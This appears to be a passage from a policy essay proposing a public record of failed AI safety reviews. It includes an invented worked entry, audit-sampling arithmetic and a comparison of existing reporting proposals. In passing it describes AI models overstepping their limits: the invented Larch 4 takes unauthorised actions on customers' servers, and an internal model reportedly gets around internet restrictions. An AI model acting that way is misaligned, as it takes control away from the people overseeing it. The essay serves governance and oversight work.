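An immediate public notice of each review would reveal the developer's unannounced products to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay before the public learns which family an internal model belongs to, with auditors and regulators told first. The 180-day limit stops a developer from hiding a failure by never reaching a decision.

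Any outside tester should file a separate statement directly with the record keeper, listing the dates of its work and saying whether it agreed with the decision. The developer could then ask for redactions in the tester's full report, but could not keep the tester's disagreement out of the record.

### A completed entry

Here is an entry for an invented model, Larch 4.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
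| Number | 2027-031 |
| Version | Larch 4, checkpoint 41 |
| Intended use | Repairing software for business customers, with access to their code and servers |
| Rules applied | Developer's safety framework, version 3 |
| Test plan and pass mark | Filed 1 March. 2,000 new repair tasks, one attempt each, at the highest effort setting. The upper end of the 95% range for unauthorised actions must be below 2% |
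| Result | Unauthorised actions in 31 tasks (1.55%; 95% range 1.1% to 2.2%). Fail |
| Other tests | 14 exploratory tests; two led staff to change a safeguard |
| Decision | On 22 March the chief executive refused release to customers, as the safety committee had advised |
| Internal use | About 300 engineers continue to use it, without access to live servers |
| Remedy | More training that rewards the model for asking permission |
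| Later version | Larch 4.1 (entry 2027-058): 12 of 2,000 new tasks (0.6%; range 0.3% to 1.0%). Released 14 June |
| Corrections | 9 April: result changed from 29 tasks to 31 after an audit |

A reader can check a decision only if the entry gives both the exact pass mark and the uncertainty. Larch 4 overstepped in 31 of 2,000 tasks, or 1.55%, against a limit of 2%. The plan required good evidence that the true rate was below 2%, which meant 27 failures or fewer, and 31 failures are compatible with a rate of 2.2%. If the company gave the press only the 1.55% result and the 2% limit, most readers would think the model had passed.

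The internal-use field shows that 300 engineers kept access to the model after the refusal. If somebody later found a hidden fault in Larch 4.1, investigators would know that Larch 4 had been in use inside the company while staff built Larch 4.1. The link to the later version lets readers compare the repaired model with the refused one.

The public statements on GPT-6.1 Astra, as Rai, Engadget and Mint reported them, would fill the fields for the model's name, intended use, decision and remedy. The result field would contain a description but no figures, and the fields for the test plan, pass mark, internal use and later version would stay blank.

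A permanent number for each model would also make incidents easier to trace. Mint reports that an internal OpenAI model got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, eight days before the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra became public. OpenAI said this was a different model, but Mint does not name it, so readers cannot tell whether it had been reviewed. If the model had an entry in the record, the incident report could cite its number.

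### Checking and correcting entries

The record keeper can check that an entry is complete and on time, but not whether it is true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own proposal, because outsiders can rarely confirm what a developer reports about its models and systems without access to them. An independent auditor should therefore choose some entries at random and compare them with the original test logs.

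Suppose a developer has 40 closed entries, and four of them contain serious errors. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who checks 20 has a 95% chance. If only one entry is wrong, an auditor who checks ten has a 25% chance of finding it. Random checks are good at exposing a habit of misreporting, but a developer could get away with a single lie about its most important model. To prevent this, auditors should check every entry for a model that might cause severe harm and sample the rest.

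Auditors also need to look for models that have no entry, by comparing the record with the developer's computing bills and lists of who has used which model. Developers have already allowed some access of this kind. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks. But they did so voluntarily, and a developer that can decline an audit is most likely to do so when the audit would find a problem.

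The auditor should decide whether the entry matches the evidence, not whether the model is safe, because competent testers can disagree about safety without anyone filing a false entry. For example, thezvi notes that on biological risk, OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had made little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. An entry should show both results.

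The dated change log in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card is a useful precedent for publishing corrections. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) explained there that it had revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because of a mistake in the test setup. The same day, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and it added an appendix with the model's results on the new versions. But the HealthBench entry does not give the old scores, so readers cannot tell from it how large the mistake was. A record of failed reviews should keep the original figures visible, because a small correction could turn a fail into a pass.

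Changes in wording matter too. thezvi noticed that on launch day OpenAI softened the GPT-6.2 Astra system card's description of self-improving AI, from something on its way to something that might happen one day.

### What existing proposals leave out

Several researchers have designed parts of such a system. McKernon and colleagues propose that governments register advanced models before public release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments, independent experts and one another. Charnock and colleagues address internal models.

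| Proposal | When the developer reports | Who can read it | What is missing on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues | Before public release, then twice a year | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is registered | The refused model |
| Kolt and colleagues | Left open | Governments, participating developers and selected experts | The decision and the pass mark |
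| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | The public gets a summary; regulators and trusted outsiders get more | Refused models that nobody uses, and the refusal of those that staff do use |

McKernon and colleagues considered registering models at an earlier stage, noting that American companies must register pesticides before manufacturing them. They decided against it because early information would be less reliable and because developers build many models that they never release, including some versions of GPT-3. That makes sense for a register of products, but unreleased models are the most important ones to include in a record of refusals.

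Their registry would also miss some failures because of how it groups models. A developer would register a family of similar models and file full details of a new version only if it was, for example, 20% larger than the previous largest or had considerably stronger dangerous capabilities. For other versions, it would report only the name. The developer could therefore report only the name of a version that was the same size as the last one but much more deceptive.

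However, their method of enforcement could be adapted. They would fine developers a share of their turnover and require business customers to use only registered models. A refused model has no customers to check its registration, but the government could withhold a registration number from a developer's next model until the developer had completed the entries for its refused models. Business customers could not use the next model until then, so the developer would have a reason to complete the entries.

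The proposal by Kolt and colleagues comes closer to recording a failure. Developers would report near misses, the results of safety tests and any cases in which internal review procedures did not work or were not followed. A regulator could learn why a model was dangerous without learning whether the developer had refused to release it. The public would not receive the reports. Only developers that contributed information on risks would receive it from others, which might persuade some to join a voluntary scheme. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

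Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers how many internal models they were using at once, and for how long, but gave those questions a lower priority. They had sensible reasons to keep the burden on developers small, but without the number of models, a reader who learned of two serious faults could not tell whether they came from three models or 30.

### Who can read each part

The proposals all limit who can see sensitive information, and a record of failed reviews would need to do the same. Everyone could read a short entry like the one for Larch 4. A regulator would also hold a fuller file with the test methods, individual results, the safety committee's advice and the reasons for each redaction. For a sample of entries, the auditor would see the original logs and internal messages, and would say publicly whether each short entry was accurate.

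Suppose Larch 4 had instead failed a test of biological weapons knowledge. The public entry would state the general danger, the pass mark and the decision. The regulator could read what the model had been able to explain. The auditor could confirm, without repeating any of the dangerous material, that the developer had not described a serious failure as a minor one.

Developers could propose redactions if they justified each one, as in European practice, but the record keeper would decide. The record keeper should never redact the fact that a review took place or its outcome, because readers need at least those to count failures.

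### Dangerous details, trade secrets and racing

McKernon and colleagues warn that the results of capability tests could show attackers how to misuse a model or get past its safeguards. Layered access deals with most of this danger, since the public does not need the prompts. Charnock and colleagues add that describing how a developer trains a model to behave well will rarely help an attacker, but details of the monitors that catch bad behaviour might.

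A spy can learn from even a short entry which unreleased model is worth stealing, and the regulator's files would also be a target. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The most dangerous material should therefore stay with the developer. The regulator could hold a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An auditor could later use the hash to check that the developer had not changed the evidence.

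Trade secrets are easier to protect because a record of failures needs little of what companies most want to hide. The fields for Larch 4 do not include the training data, the model's design or the amount of computing power. The intended use is more sensitive, since it could reveal a product that the developer still hopes to launch. The record keeper could allow a broad description, such as "software agent", until a later version was released. A small company with one project would still reveal more than a large one with 20.

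The effect on competition is harder to control. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a developer disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up their own work. News of a refusal could have a similar effect, because rivals would know they had several months to win customers. They would see this opportunity even if the public entry left out evidence of the model's capabilities. Delaying the entry by 30 days would not help much either if the repair took half a year.

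A record could also give developers excuses for weak practices. Charnock and colleagues describe companies justifying theirs by pointing to rivals whose practices are weaker still. OpenAI's framework already lets it lower its own safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Entries for models released despite a known deficiency would make such rivals easier to find, but they would also make it easier to check whether OpenAI was describing a rival accurately, so the net effect is uncertain.

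### Lawsuits, alarm and reviews written to look good

Developers have reason to fear that an honest entry will be used against them in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and a full entry on GPT-6.1 Astra could have given the state's lawyers test results. Kolt and colleagues also note that a legal duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, as economic theory predicts.

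One proposal is a legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. For a record of failed reviews, a sensible version would stop a court from treating an entry as an admission of fault, but would not protect a developer that filed a false entry or released the failed model anyway. The underlying logs would remain available as evidence, so a company's report would not prevent an injured person from winning a case against it.

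This would reduce the fear but not remove it, because a plaintiff could still use an entry to work out which documents to request, and a court in another country might ignore the safe harbour. Extending the protection to the logs would make developers feel safer but also weaken their reason to fix what they found. Layered access does not help here, because a court may be able to order the release of confidential files.

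Some entries would frighten people. The headline "AI fails bioweapon test" would be accurate both for a model that never left the laboratory and for one that 300 engineers use every day. Every entry should therefore have a neutral summary, like the one Craven describes for FDA letters. It should state who had been able to use the model and how many of the developer's other reviews had ended in approval.

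Readers can ignore that context, and a careful developer may still look worse than a careless one, as in the example of two developers with equally unsafe models. The record could also reassure people too much. McKernon and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which the public believes a model is safe because it passed a test that could not have detected the danger. Alarm is sometimes justified, since the public ought to know if several companies repeatedly failed to control their models.

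The most difficult objection is that developers would write their reviews for an audience. They could set pass marks they knew a model would meet, or have their frank discussions before the review opened. System cards already contain a lot of routine material, and thezvi says he tries to skip the parts that have to be there in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect. Charnock and colleagues think that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

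Layered access does very little about this, because letting regulators see an easy test doesn't make it harder. Regulators could compare pass marks between developers and ask why one company's was so much lower. Auditors could read the messages behind a sample of entries, and give reviewers models already known to be unsafe to see how many they caught. But a determined company could hold its difficult conversations by phone, and former employees might then be the only people able to show that the written review was staged.

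### How to tell whether the record works

Regulators should choose the measures of success before the record begins. The simplest is accuracy, the share of entries that match the evidence. If auditors checked 20 entries and 18 matched, the match rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. With 90 matches out of 100, the range would narrow to between 83% and 94%. A single developer might take years to accumulate 100 entries, so early results should cover all developers together. Auditors should separately report what share of the models they found had no entry.

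To show how long entries are delayed, the record keeper could publish the median time from decision to publication, the number of overdue entries and the longest wait. If 19 entries appeared within 30 days and the twentieth took two years, the median alone would hide the late entry, which would probably be the one people most needed to see.

It will be harder to find out whether developers learn from each other's failures. The record keeper could sort faults into fixed categories and count how often one developer repeated a fault that another had already published. That number might fall for other reasons, such as better training methods. To separate the effect of publication, the record keeper could choose at random whether to publish each fault that posed little danger after 30 days or after a year. If publication helps, other developers should repeat fewer of the faults published early.

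The numbers would be small at first. Suppose there were 20 faults in each group, and during the year developers repeated four of those published early and ten of those published late. The apparent benefit would be large, but a difference at least that big, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. The experiment would therefore need to run for several years, and the delay would do harm if the late entries turned out to be useful.

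The main way to check whether the duty to publish has made developers look less hard for problems is to count the tests they run. Auditors would need a baseline from before anyone expected the rule, which they could reconstruct from stored logs. They should also count hours of expert work. If a developer ran 40 tests on each model before and after the rule but cut the experts' time from 600 hours to 300, the test count would stay the same even though the effort had halved. A fall in hours might also mean that the developer had automated some of the work, so auditors should check whether its reviewers still caught as many of the unsafe models planted among the real ones.

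Finally, however accurate and timely it is, the record will improve oversight only if it affects decisions. To check this, regulators could count the inquiries they opened because of an entry, and survey developers and large customers about whether entries led them to add tests or change purchases.

The law could set criteria in advance for judging whether the record works. It might require at least 90% of audited entries to be accurate, allow no more than 5% to be late, and trigger a review if expert testing time per model fell by a quarter without a good explanation. Otherwise, the officials in charge could look at the results after three years and define success to fit them.
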